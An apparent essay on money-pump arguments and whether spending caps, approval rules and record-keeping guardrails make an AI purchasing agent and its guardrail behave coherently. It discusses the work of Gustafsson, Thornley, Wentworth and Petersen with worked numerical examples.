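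Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe an earlier example of Rabinowicz's, in which an agent with cyclic preferences gives up a certain gain. The agent starts with A. The seller offers B for A, then C for B, then A plus a small bonus for C, and any refusal ends the series. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C even to A plus the bonus, so it would refuse the last swap. Foreseeing that it would be left with C, it would refuse to give up B, and foreseeing that it would then be left with B, it refuses to give up A. It keeps A, but it could have had A plus the bonus by accepting all three swaps. The agent made no payment, so a cap on payments would not stop this loss. A guardrail that can only permit or block could not help either, because it cannot make the model accept an offer.

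Gustafsson would not count a guardrail as an escape from the money-pump argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he considers agents that make a plan and bind themselves to it, so that they can no longer depart from it. He replies that the ability to bind itself gives an agent an extra option, which makes this a different decision problem. The agent would still be exploited in the original one. Someone could also attach a cost to the extra option, high enough for the agent to reject it.

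So self-binding fails as a defence of cyclic preferences. The reply is a much weaker objection to using guardrails to prevent losses. The owner installs the guardrail, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have been willing to pay for it, and the owner installs it in order to change the decision problem.

These pumps also rely on the assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments* that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it could have had earlier. The LessWrong forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* notes that this applies even to Gustafsson's agents with foresight. A ban on reacquiring gives the composite some memory, because whether it blocks a trade depends on what the agent has already given up. But the $40 loss shows that this memory doesn't necessarily track the right thing.

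### When the guardrail causes the inconsistency

A guardrail can also make the model and guardrail together look inconsistent when the model alone is consistent. Suppose a model values A at $100, B at $60 and C at $20, and accepts any swap that adds more value than it costs. The model holds C, and its owner's guardrail blocks any swap that costs more than $50.

A seller offers A in exchange for C and $70. The swap would add $80 of value, so the model proposes to accept, but the guardrail blocks the payment. The seller then offers B in exchange for C and $39, and then A in exchange for B and $39. Each swap adds $40 of value and each payment is under the limit, so the model proposes to accept both and the guardrail allows them. The composite now holds A and has paid $78 for it, $8 more than the price the guardrail blocked.

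The model made no mistake, because after the block it took the best option still available. Keeping C was worth $20 to it, stopping at B was worth $21 ($60 minus the $39 it had paid), and going on to A was worth $22 ($100 minus $78). Yet an observer who saw only the completed actions would see the composite keep C when it could have had A for $70, then give up C to get A for $78. If these actions reveal preferences, and if paying less for the same thing is better, the composite's preferences form a cycle. It prefers C to A at $70, A at $70 to A at $78, and A at $78 to C.

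This doesn't contradict the result about surviving loops, because the composite never trades its way back to where it started, and the cycle appears only if a refusal counts as a preference. It is also debatable whether $78 was a dominated outcome. The seller offered A for $70, but the guardrail would never have let that payment through, so the answer depends on whether a blocked offer counts as an available option.

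The extra cost can be much larger than $8. If the seller had first offered A for $51, the guardrail would have blocked that too, and the composite would have paid $27 more than necessary. Schneider's monitors halt a program when it is about to break a rule. Halting here would have left the composite with C. A payment guardrail usually blocks one action and lets the model continue, so the model can still reach the same goods by a more expensive route.

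*Split Purchases*, a section of US government purchasing rules, prohibits holders of government purchase cards from intentionally breaking a known requirement into parts to stay under a limit. The requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. Cardholders who buy things as each need comes up are making separate purchases, but if they save up the day's needs and buy once a day, they must count them together. Checking the size of each payment therefore can't distinguish a prohibited split from legitimate purchases, because the same two payments could be either, depending on what the buyer knew and intended.

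In the worked example, a ban on intentional splitting might not help either, because the seller divided the purchase and the model could have accepted each $39 swap on its merits, with no plan to evade the limit. A guardrail could instead add up related swaps and apply the $50 limit to the total. It would then block the swap from B to A, and the composite would stop at B, having paid $39. The composite would avoid paying $78 in total, but it still couldn't get A, even for $70. If the guardrail had referred the $70 offer to an owner who valued the goods as the model did, the owner could have approved it and saved the $8.

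Limits can also make a consistent planner appear to change its mind. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse an example by Haviv in which a process is equally likely to go down either of two branches. On one branch, the planner has no choice to make and earns no reward, and the process spends 20% of its time in bad states. On the other, the planner chooses between rewards of $10 and $20 a step, but with the $20 option the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

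Before the process branches, the planner has to reject the $20 option, because its expected share of bad time would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. The best plan that satisfies the rule takes the $10. But if the planner started at the choice itself, with the same aims and the same rule, it would expect only 10% bad time from the $20 option and would take it.

Chong and colleagues restore consistency by carrying forward what remains of the allowance. On their calculation, the branch with no reward uses up 7.5 percentage points, which leaves a limit of 5% at the choice, so the planner sticks to the $10. They accept that this is not entirely satisfying, because a branch that the planner knows did not happen still restricts its choice. They conclude more broadly that constraints should apply only to things the planner can control.

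A cap on money spent avoids this oddity because it counts only payments that went through. But the model still needs to be given the remaining balance. Suppose an AI travel agent with a $100 cap has spent $60, and its model is given only the original limit. The agent plans a trip with a $35 train ticket and a $55 hotel room, which would fit within $100. The guardrail permits the ticket and then blocks the room, so the traveller has a ticket but nowhere to stay. If the model had been told that only $40 was left, the agent could have looked for a cheaper trip or asked for more money before buying the ticket.

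## What "coherent enough" can mean

None of the rules tried on the trading agent protected it from every kind of loss, though most of them limited the damage. Whether a rule makes model and guardrail together coherent enough depends on what coherence has to guarantee. There are at least four candidates, in rough order of strength:

1. Bounded losses: there is a limit to what the composite can lose over a stated period.
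2. No endless cycle: no seller can keep leading the composite round a loop of trades that leaves it poorer each time.
3. No dominated outcomes: the composite never ends up with something worse than another outcome it could have had for certain.
4. Expected utility: all the composite's choices fit one fixed scale of values.

Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the next. A $100 monthly cap limits the loss in any month, but the seller can come back every month indefinitely. The ban on reacquiring ended the cycle but left the composite holding B and $40 poorer, when it could have kept A.

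An agent can also avoid dominated outcomes without valuing its options on a fixed scale. Suppose an AI travel agent is willing to book either a seaside hotel or a city hotel, and adding a $1 voucher to the seaside hotel doesn't settle the choice. When offered the same hotel with or without the voucher, it always takes the voucher. No fixed scale can represent these preferences, because the seaside hotel would have to be worth exactly as much as the city hotel both with and without the voucher, yet worth more with it. Even so, the agent never ends up with a hotel without the voucher when it could have had the same hotel with it.

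The order is only rough because a loss bound usually applies to the owner's money, while the other standards use the decision-maker's own preferences. A model that consistently preferred the dean to have the money would be an expected-utility maximiser. It would empty the account without ever reaching an outcome that was dominated according to its own preferences.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

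The coherence argument has to get from "no dominated outcomes" to "expected utility", and AI safety writers have often said that theorems justify this step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them does. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, since they show that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that guarantee a net loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences.

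The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do for each observation it might make. A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the circumstances. However, the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences already satisfy completeness and transitivity, two of the axioms that the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

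Completeness is the harder of the two to justify. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's test for distinguishing this from indifference is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. If they are forced to pick, their choice doesn't show indifference, because it may be arbitrary.

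Gustafsson discusses a money pump against incomplete preferences that goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent swaps the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Its preferences permit both swaps, and it ends up with a dominated outcome. But its preferences don't require either swap, and it could have kept the album without acting against any of them. This makes the pump weaker than the ones against cyclic preferences.

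Thornley proposes a general rule that an agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that has given up the egg may keep the album but may not take the egg minus a dollar.

He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. A foresighted agent does this only if at least one of them is not strictly worse than A. If B is strictly worse than A, the rule requires C. The agent can't strictly prefer B to C, because then, by transitivity, C would also be strictly worse than A and the agent would not have turned down A.

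If Thornley is right, the damage goes beyond one axiom, because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete.

### The replies to Thornley

Some commenters thought completeness was a reasonable assumption. Oliver Habryka, who thought the post was wrong, wrote that its author would have to argue "more compellingly against completeness" and against other possible routes to the same conclusion. Thornley replied that the burden of proof was on the other side, because completeness rules out a familiar attitude, that of the person with the egg and the album. He argued that anyone who predicts that advanced AI will lack this attitude needs an argument, and that the money pump doesn't provide one.

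Another dispute, between the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and Thornley, was mostly about what to call a "coherence theorem". Shah offered a small theorem of his own, that an agent's preferences aren't cyclic if it puts a price on every possible switch and can't be money-pumped. He thought this counted as a coherence theorem, and that a plain-English summary of a theorem can leave out some of its conditions. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. He was happy for others to define "coherence theorem" differently, as long as they gave up the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk dominated outcomes.

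Shah and Thornley agree that the Complete Class Theorem connects domination to expected utility when preferences are complete and transitive. They disagree about whether omitting that condition is harmless. It might be if completeness were obvious, but a model that needs somebody's approval is a natural example of a system without complete preferences, as the committees below show.

Yudkowsky tried to fill the gap. He would establish transitivity by charging the agent a penny for each step round a cycle. He would establish completeness by swapping any two options the agent could not compare, in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, arguing that an agent with no preference has no reason to object. He would then rely on the Complete Class Theorem for the rest of the argument. Thornley replied that the penny pump rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity, and that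 an agent following his rule does have a reason to object to some of the swaps.

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case, and compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which escapes domination only because it has no preferences. Thornley thought this was the wrong comparison because a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A but has no preference between B and either version of A. The proof of the Complete Class Theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it starts by describing an agent's policy as a list of numbers, one for its utility in each circumstance, and this agent has no such numbers.

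Thornley seems to me to be right about the logic, but an agent can avoid domination and still behave strangely. A commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take either. But suppose that taking C would give it the chance to upgrade to B for a penny and then to A for another. It foresees that it would end up with A minus two pennies, so it takes A, and would even pay a penny to do so and avoid having the extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never settles for something worse than another outcome it could have had.

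In the same discussion, he also said he had become less convinced that predictions about advanced AI can reasonably assume agents know their future trades. This concession is more important for AI agents that buy things. Without that assumption, the agent in this example could take C, pay for both upgrades and end up two pennies short of where it could have started.

### Keeping a record outside the model

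Thornley's rule is meant for an agent, but a guardrail could enforce much of it. The guardrail would list every option the model had refused or traded away. Before each trade, it would compare the new option with those on the list and with whatever the model was about to give up, and it would block the trade if the new option was strictly worse than any of them. It would not list options it had blocked itself, and it would always let the composite keep what it had.

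Schneider's monitors could run such a check, because it depends only on the past. With three options, there are only eight possible lists to remember. As before, the hard part is knowing the model's preferences.

Suppose the record-keeper does know them, and the seller offers the trading agent the same $20 swaps as before.

| Starts with | Swap that goes through | Next swap, blocked | Ends with |
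|---|---|---|---|
| A | A for C | C for B, because B is worse than A | C |
| C | C for B | B for A, because A is worse than C | B |
| B | B for A | A for C, because C is worse than B | A |

Each time, the composite pays $20 once and ends up with something the model prefers to what it had at the start. No seller can return it to an earlier holding with less money than it had then. The upfront pump doesn't work either, because paying $20 to keep A means giving up A for A minus $20. But no fixed ranking fits the composite's behaviour. It pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, so none of the three can rank highest.

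With cyclic preferences, the rule does override the model. The composite stops at C, whereas the model alone would have gone on to B. Thornley draws the same contrast between agents that stick to a plan. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, the plan only breaks ties, but if they are cyclic, the agent must at some point choose against them. As with self-binding, this is a problem for anyone defending the agent's rationality, but not for an owner who wants to prevent losses.

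Whether stopping at C avoids a dominated outcome is debatable, because it depends on whether B counts as something the composite could have had. If B counts, C is dominated, because the model prefers B to C even at the extra $20. But A dominates B, and C dominates A, so no outcome would pass with all three available. Shah made a similar point in the comments, that it isn't clear what a dominated strategy would be when preferences are intransitive. If B doesn't count, because the guardrail would never have let the trade through, then C passes.

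Enforcing the rule from outside also has a drawback that following it from inside does not. Thornley's rule applies to what an agent finally settles on, so the agent may temporarily accept something worse to get something better. A monitor cannot distinguish a temporary holding from a final one. If the model tries to trade A for a worse item that another buyer will exchange for a much better one, the monitor blocks the first trade because it has no information about the second.

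### Approval as a committee

An approval rule doesn't require anyone to write down the model's preferences, because the approver applies their own. If every purchase needs consent, a purchase happens only when the model proposes it and the approver agrees. The composite then works like a committee of two in which each member has a veto.

The AI researcher John Wentworth analysed committees like this in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Both will agree to swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and to swap a pizza with one topping for one with both. But they won't agree to swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, because one member would always lose the topping they want. The committee therefore keeps whichever of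 the two it already has, so its choice between them depends on where it started.

This committee has incomplete preferences, even though each member has a complete ranking. It isn't indifferent between the toppings, because an indifferent committee would swap them freely and would accept a small payment to do so. Wentworth also argues the converse, that some committee with vetoes will reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycle. The committee needs one member for each separate scale on which an option has to be higher before the group accepts it, which means two members in the pizza example.

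Such a committee resists the endless cycle for the same reason as an owner who accepts only swaps that move up their ranking. Only one member needs to be consistent. If the trading agent's approver has a stable ranking and rejects every swap that isn't worth its price, the seller cannot complete the cycle, however inconsistent the model's choices are.

Vetoes also stop some good trades. *There are no coherence theorems* gives a case in which the agent can swap A for B and then B for an improved A. Say a company has an internet contract. A rival offers a different one, and if the company leaves, its old provider will offer a discount to win it back. The AI agent and the manager who approves its purchases rank the contracts as follows, with 3 as the best:

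| Contract | Model | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract | 1 | 2 |
| Old contract with discount | 2 | 3 |
| Rival's contract | 3 | 1 |

The model proposes switching to the rival and the manager refuses, so they never get the discount. Both rank the discounted contract above the old one, so if they were certain to get the offer, staying put would be a dominated outcome for both. To avoid it, each would have to make a concession. The manager would have to allow the switch, and the model would then have to agree to switch back.

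Wentworth and Nate Soares, another AI researcher, disagreed about whether this failure matters. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), the character J argues that systems which control valuable resources tend to be hard to pump, because the ones that aren't lose out to competitors. J sees no equally strong reason for them to lose preferences that depend on their history. N replies that they have an obvious reason, since such preferences can make them pass up free gains. In the terms used here, J is content with "no endless cycle", while N expects "no dominated outcomes".

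Soares persuaded Wentworth, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the earlier claim that nothing is wrong with the committee. They argue that its members can do better by signing a contract in advance in which each gives up some vetoes.

Their idea works for the internet contracts if the vetoes are in the right proportion. Suppose the company faces 100 separate decisions with one offer each. In 25, it has the old contract and can switch to the rival. In the other 75, it has the rival's contract and can return to the old provider at a discount. With both vetoes in place, it keeps 25 old contracts and 75 from the rival. Now suppose the manager agrees to allow all 25 switches, and the model agrees to allow each return with a probability of one in three. On average, the company still has 75 contracts with the rival, but the other 25 are now discounted instead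 of old. The model's average score rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and the manager's from 1.25 to 1.5.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is comparable with neither. They show that if no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the preferences. They conclude that a system that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility. If they are right, their argument would supply the link that Thornley found missing, though it would rely on contracts rather than on one of the classic theorems.

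Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. The argument requires the two members to agree about which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no odds that both accept. It also requires them to be far-sighted when they sign the contract and short-sighted when they trade. They think this combination is realistic when a designer or a training process sets a system's preferences in advance. An approval rule could also fit this description if the owner set a policy for both model and manager beforehand, but a manager who considers each request as it arrives has no such contract.

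Thornley objected in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that it considers only one way for such a system to choose, which is to veto each trade on its own merits. An agent with incomplete preferences could instead compare whole series of trades. It would reject a series if another was at least as good on every scale and better on one, and pick freely among the rest. Such an agent would see that switching and then switching back is better than not switching, and would not need a contract.

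Wentworth replied that the agent would need to know which trades were coming, and real agents seldom do. Thornley answered that the agent could use probabilities. If there is a 50% chance of a win-back offer, leaving the old provider is a gamble between the rival's contract and the old provider's discounted one, and the agent may have no preference between that gamble and staying. He compared this to someone who is reasonably unable to rank a career as an accountant against a gamble that probably leads to a career in music, with a small chance of accountancy at $1 more.

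That defends the agent against the charge of irrationality, but it does little to help the company with the internet contract. If the agent and the manager keep the contract when cancelling would have brought a win-back offer, the company misses a discount they both wanted.

### What a choice rule can guarantee

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An unexploitable agent never has preferences that compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. An agent that trades an egg for an album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because its preferences permit these trades but don't compel them.

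Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent chooses a plan that is acceptable now and that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. Like Thornley's rule, the second condition only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

The agent's preferences may be incomplete and need not be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. Under that condition, Petersen proves that even a short-sighted agent is unexploitable when it faces no uncertainty. An agent that plans ahead with the rule is opportunistic too. If it plans by backward induction, this holds even under uncertainty, including when the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen also proves that backward induction can fail without the rule's tie-breaking part.

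These proofs show that an agent can avoid dominated outcomes without maximizing expected utility, at least if it understands its situation. They don't cover the trading agent, because its preferences form the kind of cycle that Petersen excludes.

They also leave open whether the incompleteness lasts. Each time an agent turns something down, the rule limits what it may choose later, so it might gradually come to behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies, in a part written with Eric Chen, that choosing one plan doesn't turn the others into plans the agent would have rejected. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water will still walk towards one of them. If it heads for the hay, anyone watching can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

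The agent might also discover options it had never considered. Petersen proves that the rule can then force a choice between two options that the agent could not compare, but only to a limited extent. The limit depends on how the options divide into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. If the preferences and the groups are well behaved, the choice will always stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

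In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so its incomplete preferences would no longer affect what it does. This matters in practice because Thornley hoped to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Petersen thinks that what the agent would have permitted beforehand still matters, because it tests whether the agent had a preference at all. Both can be right, since one run of such an agent may look just like a run of an expected-utility maximiser, while many runs from the same starting point would reveal the difference.

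### Which guardrail meets which standard

How coherent a guardrail can make the combined system without the model's help depends on what the guardrail stores and whose preferences it uses. The table assumes that the model may have any preferences, including cyclic ones, and that the guardrail can only permit or block actions.

| Guardrail | Bounded losses | No endless cycle | No dominated outcomes |
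|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap | Yes, in money | No | No |
| Total cap | Yes, in money | Yes, until somebody tops it up | No |
| Allowlist | Only if it breaks every loop and something limits prices | Only if it breaks every loop | No |
| Approver with a stable ranking who checks every swap | Yes, as the approver values things | Yes | No |
| Record-keeper that knows the model's preferences | Yes, as the model values things | Yes | No |

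The last column is the same throughout because a guardrail that can only permit or block cannot make the model accept a good offer. To avoid passing up sure gains, the composite needs a model that plans ahead and proposes the right trades, as Petersen's agents do. The guardrail must also let those trades through, which an approver who vetoes the rival's contract fails to do.

For the same reason, a guardrail cannot guarantee that the composite maximises expected utility, and sometimes it makes the composite less consistent than the model alone. The $50 limit turned a consistent model into a composite that refused A at $70 and then paid $78 for it. A guardrail that could replace actions could guarantee a fixed scale by exchanging every proposal for whatever the owner ranked highest. The composite would then maximise the owner's utility, but the model's proposals would no longer affect what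 it did.

A guardrail that blocks every trade would also make the composite coherent. A composite that never trades has no losses and no cycles. Like Yudkowsky's rock, it can count as indifferent between all its options, so expected utility fits it perfectly. But it also misses every trade that would be a gain by the model's preferences.

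## Whether the guardrail is part of the decision-maker

A composite of agent and guardrail that never trades fits expected utility perfectly, but that doesn't make it a good trader, because someone else has removed its choices. A guardrail that blocks only some trades raises the same doubt, since it may be part of a decision-maker that has become more coherent or an external constraint on one that is as inconsistent as before.

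### Two descriptions of the same trades

Suppose the guardrail limits the trading agent's total spending to $20. The agent starts with A, and the seller offers to swap A for C and then C for B, at $20 per swap. The model proposes both swaps. The guardrail permits the first and blocks the second, so the composite ends up with C.

One description counts the guardrail as part of the decision-maker. Under this description, the seller made the decision-maker two offers, and it accepted one and declined the other, like a person who plans to make a single swap and keeps to the plan when the next offer looks tempting.

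The other description treats the model alone as the decision-maker and leaves the guardrail outside. The model's preferences are still cyclic, and the cap reduces its options. The model tried to buy B and the payment failed, so it never declined B.

Every recorded trade is consistent both with treating the guardrail as part of the decision-maker and with treating it as external. The two descriptions differ on whether the decision-maker could have had B, and therefore on whether C is a dominated outcome. If the guardrail is part of the decision-maker, it is also no longer obvious whose preferences to judge by. The model would rather have B even after paying again, but judged only by its actions, the composite of model and guardrail preferred C to B at that price.

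### What a money pump is evidence of

Whether a guardrail answers the money-pump argument depends on why being money-pumped is a problem. Some philosophers treat the losses as a sign of a fault in the preferences. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone with inconsistent probabilities. Lewis remarks that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. But he thinks the argument still holds, because a person who is open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky.

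Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1. A rule against buying both tickets prevents the certain loss, but the person still holds both opinions.

Gustafsson takes a similar view of money pumps. One objection to his upfront pump is that the agent isn't at fault for paying $20 to keep A, because it cannot make its future self turn down the later offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he replies that he is criticizing the structure of the agent's preferences, and that this structure is why the agent cannot keep A for free.

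On the other reading, only actual losses count. Forecasts about AI that rely on coherence pressure need this reading, since nobody has a reason to correct a fault that never causes a loss. Lewis's remark about the shortage of bookmakers is therefore a serious objection to such forecasts, though it doesn't weaken his own argument. A guardrail is also a good answer on this reading, to the extent that it prevents losses. The $20 cap leaves very little to lose, while the $100 monthly cap still allows losses of up to $1,200 a year.

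If losses are only a symptom of incoherent preferences, a guardrail looks like a way of refusing to deal with the bookmaker. Whether it is part of the decision-maker matters because Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible situation in which the preferences force an agent to pay for what it could have kept. If the guardrail is outside the decision-maker, it is part of the situation. It is then no defence, because the seller can still money-pump the model in a possible situation without the guardrail.

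If the guardrail were part of the decision-maker, it would be present in every possible situation and would have to work in all of them. A spending cap doesn't, as the one-cent swaps and the upfront pump showed. A rule that permits only swaps up the owner's ranking does better, but then the agent is protected because it follows the owner's ranking instead of its own preferences. So whether or not the guardrail counts as part of the decision-maker, it fails to vindicate cyclic preferences, because it either leaves them open to exploitation or replaces them with the owner's.

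Levy doubts that money pumps reveal any fault. In an earlier paper, Gustafsson had tried to show a fault without any trading, by making the agent choose from A, B and C at once. Whichever it picks, it prefers one of the others. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers among three. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome, because staying at home seems cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome. Levy argues that pairwise preferences don't settle the three-way choice even for people who have no such justification for their cyclic preferences.

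A model could likewise make circular choices between pairs of suppliers and still reliably pick the same one from a full list. That is a good objection to the argument from a single choice, but it doesn't apply to the upfront pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published six years after Levy's note, because backward induction reduces each step of that pump to a choice between two outcomes.

### Keeping to a plan

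If the guardrail counts as part of the decision-maker, the composite resembles an agent that practises resolute choice. Such an agent adopts a plan and follows it, even at points where it would otherwise have chosen differently. In the upfront pump, a resolute agent could plan to refuse all three offers and so keep A without paying.

Gustafsson's case against this relies on the same assumption as his pumps, that only what an agent can still reach affects what it is rational to choose. He calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. At the last offer in the upfront pump, the agent holds A and can swap it for C at no charge. It can no longer accept the offers it has refused, so by this principle it should ignore them and take C.

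The record-keeping guardrail blocks any option worse than one the agent gave up earlier. Whether this breaks the principle depends on whether the guardrail counts as part of the decision-maker. If the trading agent starts with C, it can buy B for $20. If it starts with A and swaps it for C, the guardrail blocks the same purchase. If the guardrail is part of the decision-maker, the combined system breaks the principle, because it treats two identical choices differently based on A, which it can no longer get. If the guardrail is external, the model would choose B both times, but B is missing from one of the decision trees.

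Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them. In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. He objects that an all-things-considered preference already includes everything the agent cares about, so acting against it is irrational. A defender might reply that the agent is still better off than if it had never made the plan. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies once the agent wants to deviate. At the last offer, the alternative to keeping A is C, which the agent prefers, rather than paying $20 for A.

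The charge of irrationality applies only to a single chooser that prefers one option and picks another. A composite of a model and its guardrail looks much like this when it blocks the model's proposals, but the model has the preference and a few lines of code do the blocking. A critic would first have to show that the model's preference is also the composite's.

In another version, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it prefers to do what it planned. Gustafsson thinks the money-pump argument still succeeds here, because the agent avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences the argument criticizes. The AI equivalent would be to retrain the model without changing the guardrail.

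The version in which the agent makes itself unable to deviate is closest to an outside guardrail. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option to the original problem, and his objection applies to software as well as people. He also finds it implausible that planning could remove an ability, since someone who has made a plan still seems able to break it. A payment rule avoids this second difficulty because it blocks the payment no matter how often the model proposes it.

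In two further versions, the agent cares about its plans. In one, it has a separate preference for being steadfast, but Gustafsson says that any such preference should be counted among its other preferences. In the other, it distinguishes outcomes by how it reached them, so getting C by breaking a plan is a different outcome from simply getting C. He replies that having adopted a plan is no reason to stick to it, and that the lost chance of a free A is a sunk cost. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Without some limit like this, one could justify any series of choices by redescribing the outcomes.

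Descriptions of a composite need the same care. The $50 limit led one composite to refuse A at $70 and then pay $78 for it in two instalments. The cycle disappears if buying A with one large payment counts as a different outcome from buying it with two small ones. That might be fair if the owner cared about the size of single payments. If the owner cares only about the goods and the total cost, the new labels make the composite look consistent, but the owner still pays the extra $8.

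In the remaining version, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help with cyclic preferences, since the agent in the upfront pump prefers to deviate, but it protects agents with incomplete preferences, much as Thornley's rule against taking anything worse than an earlier option does. Gustafsson replies that if the agent doesn't prefer the plan, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational.

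Gustafsson has defended this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Decision-Tree Separability amounts to denying agents a memory. Answering a similar proposal, Gustafsson wrote that memory was not the problem, because an agent may remember that it could have had A but has no reason at the later node to count that against A minus a dollar. He added that he didn't see why judging options by their consequences should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

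An owner does have a reason to build a guardrail around the agent. The owner pays for the whole series of trades and can look at the total cost, even if each trade made sense when the model made it. The defence of Decision-Tree Separability concerns what an agent has reason to do at a node. It does not settle what somebody else has reason to build around the agent.

### Policies fixed in advance

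People who think agents should be updateless raise a more radical objection. An updateless agent chooses the best overall policy in advance and carries it out whatever it later learns. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an unsigned essay, says that Decision-Tree Separability is wrong, because success in some decision problems depends on caring about branches that can no longer happen.

The usual illustration is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But once the coin has landed on heads, the agent can only lose $100 or keep it. Decision-Tree Separability implies that it should refuse,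 and agents that refuse never get the $10,000.

Gustafsson replies briefly on the forum that giving up separability amounts to a form of resolute choice, which he has already rejected. That won't persuade anyone who thinks, because of the $4,950, that he was wrong to reject it. According to the essay, his replies on foresight and resolute choice depend on separability, so a critic who denies it has little reason to accept them.

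Even so, updatelessness does little to help an agent with cyclic preferences. In the upfront pump there are four policies, which lead to A minus $20, B, C or A. An updateless agent has to pick the best policy, but a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best policy to pick. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a rule that would at least exclude paying the $20, since A beats A minus $20 and also beats everything that A minus $20 beats. That leaves A, B and C, with no basis for choosing among them. The essay still takes the view that preferences should be transitive.

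A guardrail is also a policy fixed in advance, but the owner fixes it. The owner can rank the four results even if the model can't, and can block every offer that leads away from the best one. The defence of updateless agents doesn't automatically apply to guardrails, because it justifies a policy by what it achieves for the agent that follows it, and the owner's policy may serve only the owner.

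### Whether there is a fact about the boundary

Perhaps nothing about the system itself determines where the decision-maker ends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments the observer has to make. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on the frame.

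They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They argue that whether a causal model can distinguish such cases depends on which variables it includes. A causal diagram of an agent's payments might include the AI model's proposal and the guardrail's verdict, or only the payment.

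Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a spending cap could count as having the goal of keeping the total below $100. Abel and colleagues think a further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. One candidate is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's question of whether it is useful to explain the system as having goals. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs seems to adjust its behaviour, but it is also a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

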